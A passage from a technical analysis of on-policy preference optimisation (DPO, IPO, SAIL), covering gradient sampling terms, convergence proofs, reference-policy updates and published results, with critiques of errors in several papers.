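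The sampling terms sometimes favour the better response. At π⋆, the policy's margins match the labeller's odds, so the average F of a pair is minus the entropy of its label, which measures how uncertain the result is. If the responses fall into two levels of quality, the rarer level has more predictable comparisons, and the terms raise its probability. In the A, B, C example, the rare response is bad. Suppose instead that an excellent response has a reward of ln 4.5 and a reference probability of 1%, while every other response has a reward of 0. With β = 1, its optimal probability is 4.3% and its f is −0.48, compared with −0.68 for the others. The terms therefore push the best response above its optimal probability. They do so because it is rare, so concentration on preferred responses is not a general property of the objective.

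### Objectives that do raise preferred responses

The published result closest to the concentration claim appears to be Pan and colleagues' analysis of the half-on-policy case. In that case, the gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which concentrates probability on them. But those responses come from a fixed outside source, so the policy does not affect what it is trained to imitate.

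Differentiating the sampling is more useful when the preferred responses are fixed and only the rejected response is sampled from the policy. The extra term is then the average of F times s(y_l). For small β, F is approximately −ln 2 + h/2. The constant averages to zero, and so does the preferred response's part of h, because it is independent of y_l. The rejected response's part gives −β/2 times the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is of the same order as the fine-tuning term. The policy therefore learns from the fixed responses while the sampling term pulls it towards the reference. In the fully on-policy objective, the preferred responses also come from the policy, so the gradient no longer separates this simply.

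A supervised term on y_w never pushes the preferred response down, and Razin and colleagues prove that giving that response a larger weight than the rejected one has a similar effect. The sampling terms instead add

(F − b)[‖s(y_w)‖² + s(y_w)·s(y_l)],

which can have either sign. When the two scores point in similar directions, as they do in pairs prone to likelihood displacement, the bracket is positive and a below-average F lowers the preferred response. Without a baseline, every such pair lowers it. In the earlier example with s(y_w) = (1, 0) and s(y_l) = (2, 1), at β = 0.1 and h = 0, the direct term changes the preferred response's log-probability by −0.05 per unit of learning rate, and the raw sampling terms add −2.08.

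### Diversity and exploration

According to Ding and colleagues, the gradient steers the generation of both responses to maximise F. They say this happens when the responses are as diverse as possible, which makes exploration efficient. They do not claim that their extra terms concentrate probability. Agrawal repeats their interpretation.

The two-response example partly supports this. The full objective keeps q at 0.72 instead of 0.80, so the two samples differ in 40% of pairs instead of 32%. Two responses with very different log-ratios can also produce a large margin if the labeller prefers the one with the higher log-ratio.

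Diversity in this sense depends on how training has changed the responses' probabilities and has little to do with their content. F depends on a response only through the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. In the earlier table of four responses, two pairs had the same F although their reward gaps were 2.5 and 0.3. Two essays with opposite conclusions count as similar if training has raised their probabilities by the same factor, while two paraphrases count as different if training has made one more likely and the other less. G rises when A or B disappears, even though they could be different answers to the same question.

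Exploration usually means trying responses the policy would seldom produce, to find out whether they are good. The sampling terms can only reweight responses the policy has already sampled. They may keep the policy sampling poor or unusual responses for longer, which gives the labeller more varied material, but they do not favour a response because its quality is uncertain. *Self-Exploring Language Models* addresses this with a different bilevel objective, which adds an explicit bias towards responses that might have high rewards, on the grounds that random sampling from a reward-maximising model does not explore widely enough.

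### A policy that is stable on its own data, and one that is optimal

The two destinations, 0.80 and 0.72, correspond to a general distinction in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data it causes, with those data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would itself cause.

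Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the forecast chance of heads is ½ + θX, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and its forecasts are correct. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these values of θ are 0.222 and 0.25. When X = 1, the optimal model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, but the true chance is 72.5%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, 0.2000 compared with 0.2006, because its stronger forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

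On-policy DPO fits the same framework if the loss is −F and the data are the pairs the policy generates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, π⋆ is stable because no policy has a higher average F on pairs drawn from π⋆. Updating with a stop-gradient means taking one step on the current data, collecting new data and repeating, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated gradient descent. The maximiser of G is the performative optimum. Like the coin forecaster, it is somewhat less accurate on each comparison but generates comparisons that are easier to predict.

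A stable model can be far from an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close when the loss is strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that their bound can be too loose to be useful. In one instance of its construction, a model with parameter θ causes the data z = 0.75θ and has the loss ½θ² − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero. But a model's loss on the data it causes is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining leads to the worst model in the class.

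Miller and colleagues treat this as a reason to optimise performative risk directly. The reason applies to preference training only if the developer's goal is a low loss. A bank may benefit from outcomes that it can predict, but the developer of a language model wants good responses, and the DPO loss only measures how well the policy's implicit reward predicts the labels. When the policy also determines which comparisons it is assessed on, training can lower the loss by favouring comparisons whose labels are easy to predict, whether or not the responses are good. For the RLHF objective J, with a Bradley-Terry labeller and a policy that can represent π⋆, the right target is the stable point rather than the performative optimum.

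This weakens the claim in *PARL* that ignoring the dependence makes the reward objective incorrect. If the data cover every response and the policy can represent π⋆, the source of the pairs does not change the optimum, so the sampling terms have no error to correct. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) likewise assumes the same optimum for every sampler it compares.

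The argument for resampling is stronger when the reward model cannot represent the labeller's preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the best approximation then depends on which responses the model has to fit. A reward model fitted to an early policy's responses is no longer the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited data. This problem can be addressed by sampling new pairs from the later policy or by reweighting the old pairs to match its distribution. Neither method requires rewarding the policy for generating pairs that are easy to fit, so differentiating the sampling needs a separate justification.

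### The shape of the full objective

Differentiating the sampling also makes the optimisation harder to analyse. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, for a fixed sampling distribution that covers every response, the DPO problem is equivalent to a convex one with a unique solution. This guarantee does not extend to G. In the A, B, C example, G has a peak in the interior but reaches a higher value near the edge, where the probability of A is close to zero.

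*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses G for policies whose logits are linear in the parameters, as when only the last layer of a model is trained. It proves that G is strongly concave, and so has a single peak, within a certain distance of the starting parameters, as long as β times that distance is below 0.174. If features have length at most one, no margin within that distance can exceed 0.35, so the policy can imply at most a 59% chance that one response beats another. In the A, B, C example, π⋆ implies an 82% chance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so G may remain concave further out.

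Differentiating the sampling terms again produces F times the curvature of the log-probabilities. Both factors are negative, so their product is positive and bends G upwards, and it grows as training creates larger margins. Wu, Liu and colleagues counter this by subtracting γ KL(π_ref ‖ π), and they prove that a large enough γ makes the regularised objective strongly concave throughout a bounded set of parameters. The KL term is the reverse of the divergence in J. It averages over the reference policy's responses and grows without limit if the policy stops producing one of them. In the A, B, C example, it would prevent the policy from eliminating A.

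The guarantee concerns the average of F, including its bias towards predictable pairs, and does not show that the policy approaches the RLHF optimum. The proof also assumes that the sampled gradients average to the gradient of the full regularised objective, which is not true of the printed algorithm. The algorithm computes F on pairs that the policy has already sampled and differentiates the result, which gives the direct term and the KL penalty but no sampling terms.

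Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, find a similar loss of convexity when a labeller ranks a list of K responses instead of choosing between two. With fixed lists and linear logits, their loss is convex and training can approach the global optimum. If the lists are instead sampled from the current policy, they can guarantee only that training approaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may not be the global optimum.

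Longer lists also make the baseline more important. At the reference policy, the model gives all K! rankings equal probability, so the log-probability of any ranking is −ln K!, which is −0.69 for two responses, −3.18 for four and −10.6 for eight. This number multiplies the score of every response in the list, and at the reference it adds only noise, which a baseline can remove.

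## Training with the extra terms

Adding the sampling terms takes one extra line of code. If F is held constant, the gradient of F log π(y) is F s(y). The trainer therefore sums the log-probabilities of the two responses, multiplies the sum by a copy of F that blocks gradients, and adds the result to the objective. In the training loop, the lines that compute the loss become:

```
lw, ll = logp(policy, yw), logp(policy, yl)
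h = beta * (lw - logp(reference, yw)) - beta * (ll - logp(reference, yl))
F = log(sigmoid(h))
weight = stop_gradient(F - b)          # b is the baseline
loss = loss - F - c * weight * (lw + ll)
```

With c = 0, this is ordinary on-policy DPO. With c = 1 and b = 0, it is the full gradient without a baseline. The direct term already uses both log-probabilities, so the new line requires no extra pass through the model.

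### The baseline and the published code

A running average of F from earlier batches works as a baseline because it does not depend on the current samples. The average over the current batch is simpler, but it includes each pair's own F. In a batch of B pairs, with one fresh pair per prompt, this on average multiplies the sampling terms by 1 − 1/B, which shrinks them by about 3% for 32 pairs without changing their direction.

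A baseline also limits the damage from sampling at a temperature other than 1. In the earlier example, three tokens were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If each token is a whole response and F is −0.69, the uncentred sampling terms change the three logits by −0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, which flattens the distribution for no good reason. Subtracting a baseline of −0.69 from F removes this effect.

Ding and colleagues use no baseline and generate responses with each model provider's recommended settings. They add the sampling terms through gradient hooks, functions that modify a gradient during backpropagation. In their published listing, the hooks divide F by the response's log-probability. This is an error because the hooks act on a log-probability; the division would be correct if they acted on a probability. Since F and the log-probability are both negative, the result is positive, and the hooks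 raise the likelihood of both responses where the derived formula lowers it. For F = −0.69 and a log-probability of −42, the weight is +0.016 instead of −0.69.

The division also means that a constant F no longer averages to zero. Responses with log-probabilities closer to zero get larger weights, so on average the hooks favour short responses and those that already have high probability under the policy. If the experiments used this code, they tested a different update from the one in the derivation.

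### Three sources of responses and labels

SAIL has three variants, whose abbreviations give the sources of the prompts, responses and labels, in that order. D stands for the dataset, P for the policy and R for a reward model.

| Variant | Responses | Labels | Added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | dataset | policy | label term |
| DPP | policy | policy | sampling terms and label term |
| DPR | policy | reward model | sampling terms |

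Each variant applies to a share of the training pairs, which Ding and colleagues call the mixture weight. The rest are dataset pairs with their original labels and get the ordinary DPO loss. A second setting, the coefficient, scales the added terms. DDP doesn't need to generate responses. It swaps the preferred and rejected responses in each selected pair with probability 1 − σ(h), the policy's estimate of the chance that the dataset label is wrong.

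### The label term

When the policy supplies the label, y_w wins with probability σ(h), and the logarithm of that probability is F. The label's own score is therefore ∇F, and the product rule adds a third part to the gradient:

E[F ∇F] = ½ E[∇(F²)].

In code, this means adding ½F² to the objective without stopping gradients. If only a fraction λ of the labels comes from the policy, the label term is averaged over just those labels and multiplied by λ.

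To see what such labels teach, take two responses y and y′, and let p be the policy's probability that y wins. If y wins, ∇F is β(1 − p)[s(y) − s(y′)]. If y′ wins, it is −βp[s(y) − s(y′)]. The first happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the direct term averages to

β[p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p][s(y) − s(y′)] = 0.

The policy's labels agree with its predictions on average, so they give it nothing to correct. For a given pair of responses, only the label term is left, and it averages to

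βp(1 − p)[log p − log(1 − p)][s(y) − s(y′)] = βp(1 − p)h[s(y) − s(y′)],

where h is the margin of y over y′. If h is positive, the term raises y relative to y′, and if h is negative, it does the opposite. It therefore strengthens whichever preference the policy already has, right or wrong.

With a coefficient of 0.2, the label term multiplies the direct gradient by 1 + 0.2F. If the policy gives y a 90% chance of winning, this factor is 0.98 when y wins and 0.54 when y′ wins, so the policy learns less from labels that contradict it. If the policy gives a label less than a 0.7% chance, the factor is negative and the update goes against the label.

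Fresh responses don't solve this problem. Consider an example with two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, where training uses only self-labelled pairs and all the extra terms are at full strength. The calculated final probability of the first response is 0.87 if it starts at 0.55 and 0.13 if it starts at 0.45, regardless of the quality of the responses.

Dataset labels limit the drift. If one response wins 80% of the dataset's comparisons, the policy supplies 40% of the labels, and the coefficient is 0.2, then the policy's implied win rate settles at 83%. This small exaggeration is harmless if the dataset favours the better response.

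Other self-labelling methods treat the labels as fixed data, so they have no label term. One example is the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which builds each round's pairs from the model's implicit rewards. For unreliable labels, Wu, Qian and colleagues use a robust loss that gives a weight ρ to the ranking that most contradicts the policy's current scores, which is roughly the reverse of self-labelling. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, if a labeller always picks the same winner, training brings the implied win rate to 90% instead of driving it towards 100%.

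### Results for the three variants

Ding and colleagues chose their settings using Qwen1.5-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) and a 10,000-example split of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained for five epochs with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. GPT-4 compared each model's response with the dataset's preferred response. They reused the chosen settings to train Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion) for one epoch on UltraFeedback. On that dataset, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and the model won if its score was higher.

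| Method | Qwen gain over DPO (points) | Qwen extra time | Phi-3 win rate | Llama-3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-bench | Llama-3 MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| DDP | 3.9 | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| DPP | 11.6 | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| DPR | 11.4 | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

DPP and DPR had clearly higher win rates than DPO on every model. DDP had a lower win rate than DPO on Llama-3 and a lower MT-bench score on Phi-3, although Ding and colleagues conclude that all three variants improve on DPO. The tables give no error bars, so the differences between DPP and DPR may be noise.

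DDP also produced the largest margins on held-out pairs. On Llama-3, its average margin was 4.30, compared with 3.32 for DPO, even though the win rate fell. Ding and colleagues suspect that DDP overfits to responses like those in the dataset. The label term could also be part of the explanation, because it widens margins without adding information about quality.

The best mixture weight was 0.4 for DDP and 0.3 for DPP and DPR. The best coefficient was 0.2 for DDP and DPP, and 0.3 for DPR. A mixture weight above 0.3 or a coefficient above 0.4 could make DPP unstable and reduce its performance. For DPR, more fresh pairs generally helped, but the researchers capped the share at 0.3 to limit training time.

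### Fresh samples or extra terms?

DPP and DPR differ from the DPO baseline both in training on some fresh responses and in adding terms to the gradient. Separating the two effects requires a run with the same fresh responses and the coefficient on the extra terms set to zero. Ding and colleagues do not report such a run, so the gains cannot be credited to the extra terms.

Fresh responses are at least as plausible a cause of the gains. DDP adds a term but uses no fresh responses, and its gains were small or absent. Labels matter too, because DPR gets new information from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the DPO baseline never uses. DPP has no such source, so its 11-point gains are more surprising and most in need of a control run.

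Ding and colleagues did not use iterative DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as main baselines because both take more computation. They claim in the abstract that SAIL significantly improves on the best iterative RLHF methods, but their results tables compare it only with ordinary DPO and the starting models. DPR also trained for 2.9 times as long as DPO on Qwen, so the comparison with DPO does not hold computation equal.

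Agrawal comes closer to the missing control in experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In both the DPO and SAIL runs, the model trained in each iteration on pairs built from its own outputs in the previous one. His formula multiplies the sampling terms by a coefficient, which is zero in the DPO run. The tasks were writing positive film reviews, avoiding toxic text and answering questions. A coefficient of about 0.3 worked for film reviews and about 0.1 for question answering.

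Agrawal concludes that SAIL consistently outperformed DPO. This is the best available evidence for the sampling terms, but it is weak. He plots the results as curves but gives no table of scores, and tuning the coefficient gave SAIL an extra chance to do well. The pairs were also an iteration old, so the constant part of F would not have averaged out exactly.

### The convergence analysis

Wu, Liu and colleagues ask whether gradient steps on the full objective G reach its maximum. Their analysis of linear-logit policies assumes that

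- every feature vector has length at most one, and the parameters stay within a distance R of their starting values,
- every direction in parameter space changes the policy's probabilities by at least a fixed amount (a lower bound on the Fisher information),
- the sampled gradients average to the true gradient and have bounded variance,
- the gradient does not change too quickly as the parameters move.

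They derive a bound on that last rate from the first assumption, but find it too loose to be useful, so they assume a smaller bound. They guarantee strong concavity only up to a βR of about 0.174, the point where log(2 + e^(2x) + e^(−2x)) equals e^(2x), with x = βR.

The proof of this threshold contains a sign error. The final bound treats the product of F and the curvature of the log-probabilities as helping concavity, but this term works against it. With the sign corrected, the bound becomes −e^(2x) − 2x, which is negative for every radius and so never guarantees concavity.

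The theorem itself also fails in the A, B, C example. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, added to A's logit, and starts from the uniform reference with β = 0.1. The second derivative of G at the start is then +0.0036, so G curves upwards where the theorem requires it to curve downwards. The same happens for any β below 0.42. Raising A's probability from one third improves the policy's predictions and also pairs A with the other two responses more often, so each step increases the benefit of the next.

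With the sign corrected, the KL penalty still works in principle, but the same argument requires its weight γ to exceed 2e^(2βR) + 4βR, which is always at least 2. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Under strong concavity and the other assumptions, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the penalised maximum grows roughly as (1/ε) log(1/ε).

A drawback of a large penalty is that it moves the maximum towards the reference policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues bound the shift by a multiple of γ divided by the strength of the concavity. This strength also grows with γ, so the bound levels off but doesn't vanish in the range where the guarantee applies. For policies with arbitrary parameters and no penalty, they prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, using on the order of 1/ε² samples.

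### Results with the KL penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues tested the penalised method, SAIL-RevKL, with the same three language models. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the datasets. The last three rows come from runs that trained only the final layer, as the theory assumes, and show results for the best of three values of γ.

| Model and training data | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
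|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-3, UltraFeedback | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 22% | 23% | 34% |
| Qwen, final layer only | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Phi-3, final layer only | 13% | 16% | 23% |
| Llama-3, final layer only | 0% | 5% | 13% |

The penalty raised the win rate in every row, but win rates alone overstate its benefit because ties were common. In the main Phi-3 test, SAIL tied 60% of its comparisons and lost 25%, while SAIL-RevKL tied 40% and lost 30%. SAIL's average score was also closer to that of the reference responses, falling 0.15 points below it compared with 0.30 for SAIL-RevKL. All the percentages are whole numbers, so each row may rest on 100 comparisons. If so, an 11-point gain like Llama-3's is less than two standard errors.

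The final-layer runs used γ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, far below the value of 2 that the corrected argument requires, so the theorem does not explain their improvement. A penalty can help by keeping the policy close to a good starting model.

In four simulated robot tasks, SAIL-RevKL also did better than SAIL without the penalty. The differences in average reward ranged from negligible (0.09 standard deviations) to large (0.87 standard deviations).

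Without the penalty, SAIL beat DPO by only 1 to 4 points in the main language-model tests, much less than the gains Ding and colleagues report for DPP and DPR. The printed algorithm also leaves out the sampling terms. If the runs followed it, the SAIL column shows results for on-policy DPO with the coefficient on those terms set to zero, and the table provides no evidence about their effect.

### When to include the terms

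On-policy DPO should use c = 0 by default. Under a Bradley-Terry labeller, the stationary point of the direct term is already the RLHF optimum, and the sampling terms move the policy away from it. Including them is reasonable as an experiment if every pair is fresh, F has a baseline, and a second run with c = 0 uses the same prompts, labeller and amount of generation. The comparison needs several seeds because the effect may be only a few points.

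The sampling terms stop DPO's margins from growing without limit, so they may also be useful when labellers are nearly always consistent. Soft labels and IPO also limit the margins, but without rewarding the policy for generating predictable pairs, so they are better first choices.

The label term needs a different justification. It can help when the dataset labels are noisy and the policy is usually right, because it gives less weight to labels that are improbable under the policy. A developer can check this on a sample of pairs with careful human labels. If the policy matches those labels less often than the dataset does, the term will mostly preserve the policy's mistakes.

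## Repeated rounds, reference updates and loss of diversity

In the A, B, C example, the RLHF optimum leaves C with a probability of 0.10. If the reference policy stays fixed, DPO converges to that optimum no matter how many rounds it runs. Some developers instead copy the policy into the reference after each round. With β = 1, each completed round then multiplies the odds of A against C by 4.5, so the probability of C falls from 0.33 to 0.10, then to 0.024 and 0.0055.

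This concentration occurs even without the sampling terms, for example when each round uses a stop-gradient or reuses the same fixed pairs that cover all three responses. It happens because the KL penalty measures only the distance from the previous round's policy, so the distance covered in earlier rounds is not penalised. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to π_ref e^(nr/β), which is the optimum for the original reference with β divided by n. Between the first and third rounds, the average reward rises from 1.35 to 1.50, but J, measured against the original reference, falls from 1.20 to 1.12.

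### How far the reference follows the policy

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models repeated rounds with three settings. The first, α, sets how far the reference follows the policy. Each round's reference is proportional to π^α π_ref^(1−α), where π is the latest policy and π_ref is the original reference. The second, λ, is the probability that a response comes from the current policy rather than a fixed distribution. The third, β, controls the strength of each update, with a smaller β giving a stronger update. The paper's β is one over the β used here, so the formulas below differ from the paper's.

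For DPO with a Bradley-Terry labeller and a partial update of the reference, the policy approaches π_ref e^(r/(β(1−α))), up to normalisation, if every round runs to completion. Setting α to 0.5 therefore gives the same limit as halving β, and setting it to 0.9 gives the same limit as dividing β by ten.

Some methods have no such limit. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BPO*, describe Trust-Region DPO, a method for fixed datasets. It either copies the policy into the reference at intervals or makes the reference a moving average of past policies. A moving average slows the drift but does not stop it, because the original reference gradually drops out of the average. The table gives the probability of C after different numbers of rounds, with β = 1 and all averages taken over log-probabilities.

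| Reference for the next round | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Half policy, half original reference | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Half policy, half previous reference | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.0001 |
| Copy of the policy | 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.0055 | 0.0000001 |

The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of responses. With a copied reference, this number falls from 3 to 2.6, then 2.2, then 2.1. It can't go below 2 because A and B remain equally likely in this exact calculation.

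Sampling noise removes that floor. Suppose each round's estimate of the log-odds between A and B has an independent error with standard deviation s. With a fixed reference, every round starts from the same policy, so the error stays at s. With a copied reference, the errors accumulate to s√n after n rounds, so one of two equally good responses tends to take most of the probability by chance. For α below 1, the error levels off at s/√(1 − α²), which is 2.3s for α = 0.9.

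### The case for a moving reference

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the reference should be the model that wrote the current pairs. Feedback is most informative about responses that model is likely to produce, so they want to keep the next policy close to it. Their method divides training into F phases, and at the start of each it copies the policy into the reference and samples new pairs from it. With F = 1 this is ordinary offline training, and at the other extreme the pairs and the reference change at every step.

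They tested it on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with β = 0.1 and three random seeds. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged whether a response beat a human-written one. Every run in the table used fresh pairs at each step. SLiC, the third loss in the table, is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1.

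| Loss | Summaries, fixed reference | Summaries, moving reference | Three-task average, fixed | Three-task average, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2% | 89.5% | 88.3% | 93.6% |
| IPO | 83.7% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| SLiC | 82.6% | 89.3% | 88.2% | 92.2% |

The moving reference gave better results under all three losses, and the gains on summaries are much larger than the variation between seeds. The three losses also scored within a point of one another on that task. This may be because, at a margin of zero, all three gradients point along s(y_w) − s(y_l) and differ only in length.

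It is less clear that the position of the reference explains the gain. Nothing in these runs pulled the policy back towards the original model, so it could move much further than in the runs with a fixed reference. Xu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for every method. A run with a fixed reference and a smaller β would show how much of the gain comes from weaker regularisation. This control matters more because the reward model is shared, and a policy that moves further can also exploit that model's mistakes.

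Frequent copying also made training unstable, so Xu and colleagues trained five sets of LoRA weights together and merged them for use. They gave the competing methods the same ensemble. With just one additional phase (F = 2), their DPO variant reached 80.2% on summaries, against 72.0% for offline DPO. The variant both changes the reference and replaces half the pairs with fresh ones, so this comparison does not separate the two effects.

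### Why DPO can ignore where the pairs came from

The table of reference schedules did not specify where the response pairs came from. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with unlimited data covering every response, their source does not affect the optimal policy, because that policy minimises the expected loss on every pair. Changing the sampling distribution only changes the weight given to each pair's loss.

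*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also proves the converse, that the preferences must fit a Bradley-Terry model if the DPO optimum is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the responses. The proof concentrates the sampling on two responses at a time, which forces the policy to match the true win rate for that pair. A policy that matches the win rate for every pair defines a set of rewards that explains all the preferences.

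Circular preferences cannot meet this condition. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and that the reference is uniform. If the dataset samples the three equally, DPO gives each a probability of one third. If 60% of the samples are C and the rest are split equally between A and B, DPO favours B, which beats C. It gives B a probability of 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. More data in the same proportions would not change this, because the proportions determine which compromise has the lowest loss.

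Even with Bradley-Terry preferences, the result fails if the sampler never produces some responses or the policy cannot represent the optimum. Limited data are also a problem, and updating the reference makes the shortage worse. Once the probability of C falls to 0.0055, only about 11 of every 1,000 fresh pairs compare it with another response. If early labels had wrongly marked C as bad, later rounds would provide few comparisons that could correct the mistake.

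### IPO depends on the opponents

IPO's solution depends on the sampling distribution even under Bradley-Terry. If μ is the distribution that supplies both responses and w_μ(y) is the true win rate of y against a sample from μ, then

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(w_μ(y)/β).

Online IPO's equilibrium is the case in which μ is the policy itself.

The sampling distribution can therefore widen or narrow the gap between two responses. Suppose an excellent response beats a good one 75% of the time, the good one beats a poor one 75% of the time, and the excellent one beats the poor one 90% of the time. If their sampling probabilities shift from one third each to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the excellent response goes from 8.7 to 11.0 times as likely as the good one, while the good response goes from 8.7 to 6.7 times as likely as the poor one.

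*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* includes a theorem on when shifting the sampling towards better responses widens the gap between two responses. It assumes strong transitivity, which means that the responses can be ranked so that, among any three, the highest beats the lowest at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the lowest. IPO then never reverses this ranking, whatever the sampling. The gap between two responses grows if the better one's advantage in win rate is larger against strong opponents. More precisely, for every m, its average advantage against the top m responses must be at least its average advantage against all of them.

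The excellent response meets this condition against the good one, but the good response doesn't meet it against the poor one. The strict increase stated in the printed theorem also requires at least one of these inequalities to be strict. In the original A, B, C example, A's advantage over C is 0.32 against every opponent, so changing the sampling doesn't alter the gap.

The condition often holds for the good responses in a long list of mostly poor candidates. The paper considers a Bradley-Terry case with K responses, H of them good, where every poor response has a reward at least δ below every good one. Any two good responses must also differ in reward by at least 8(H/K + e^(−δ)). For 10 good responses among 10,000 and δ = 7, that minimum is only 0.015. Sampling more from the top then widens the gap between every pair of good responses, which makes the policy more selective and less varied.

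On-policy sampling can also correct a ranking mistake. Suppose response A beats each of B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. Under uniform sampling, B has a higher average win rate than A because it beats C so often, and IPO with β = 0.1 makes B 2.7 times as likely as A. A has the higher average win rate only if C supplies less than a ninth of the samples. Sampling from the policy makes C rare enough, and at online IPO's equilibrium A, B and C have probabilities of 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05.

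For any fixed sampling distribution, the paper constructs preferences under which IPO fails to rank such a winner first. It also proves that whenever a winner exists, IPO ranks it first under some sampling distribution. Finding that distribution requires some knowledge of the preferences, which a policy gradually gains as it trains.

### Oscillation under circular preferences

For the circular preferences above, the uniform policy is the equilibrium of online IPO. Repeated rounds may still never reach it. Suppose each response beats the next with probability ½ + a and the original reference and fixed sampling distribution are uniform. The paper proves that the equilibrium is unstable if

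α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

Each round multiplies a small deviation by the square root of the left-hand side and rotates it from one response towards another. With 80% win rates, a is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 3 at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference and fully on-policy pairs.

The policy starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for A, B and C. The first round makes C the most likely response, at 0.44, because C beats A. B leads after the second and third rounds, A after the fourth with 0.77, and C after the fifth with 0.86. Each round produces the policy that does best against the previous one, but that policy does poorly against the next.

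One way to stop this is to reduce λ below 0.58, which makes the equilibrium stable in the example. In this model λ applies to each response separately, so at λ = 0.5 only a quarter of the pairs have both responses from the current policy. If a developer instead mixes complete on-policy pairs with dataset pairs in equal parts, half of them do. IPO-MD also dilutes the policy's samples, but it mixes by multiplying probabilities, so the 0.58 threshold does not apply.

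Ending rounds early also helps. In this example, deviations shrink even with λ = 1 if training covers less than half the distance to each round's solution, measured in log-probabilities. This is consistent with online IPO converging when it resamples after every small step. Neither remedy works if the developer copies the policy into the reference each round. With α = 1, the left-hand side exceeds 1 for every positive λ, so deviations keep growing, and weaker updates only slow their growth.

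DPO becomes unstable more easily than IPO. The sigmoid has a slope of ¼ at zero, so DPO needs four times IPO's margin to match a small departure from a 50% win rate, which makes the second term in its condition 16 times as large. With a fixed reference and fully on-policy pairs, the equilibrium in the example is unstable for IPO when β is below 0.17 and for DPO when β is below 0.69. At the common setting of β = 0.1, both would be unstable with preferences this circular if every round ran to completion.

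### Settings that guarantee convergence

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives a sufficient condition under which IPO rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point:

α + λN/(2β) < 1.

Here N is the spectral norm of the win-rate table after subtracting ½ from every entry, and it measures how strongly the responses beat one another. For the circular example, N is 0.52, so at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference, the condition guarantees convergence for λ below 0.38. For λ between 0.38 and 0.58, the equilibrium is stable against small deviations, but the theorem doesn't rule out other behaviour from distant starting points.

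In general, N can be as large as (K − 1)/2 for K responses. With 1,000 candidates and β = 0.1, the worst-case condition allows a λ of only 0.0004, which is useless for a language model. The paper gives a better bound when most pairs are exact ties.

The convergence condition no longer depends on K, the number of responses, if we define the distance between two policies as the largest difference in the log-ratio they give to any pair of responses. Two policies at distance R differ by at most R/4 in the probability they give to any set of responses. The difference between two win rates therefore changes by at most λR/2. Dividing by β shows that one round multiplies the distance by at most α + λ/(2β). With a fixed reference, convergence is guaranteed when λ is below 2β, so even fully on-policy IPO converges if β is above 0.5. This condition is still conservative.

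The corresponding condition for DPO is much stricter because it depends on the rarest response in the sampling mixture. With four equally likely responses in the fixed distribution, λ = 0.5 and a fixed reference, the condition requires β to exceed 128. If the preferences fit Bradley-Terry, DPO converges for any α below 1 without such a condition, because its solution in each round does not depend on the sampling.

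### Collapse under consistent rankings

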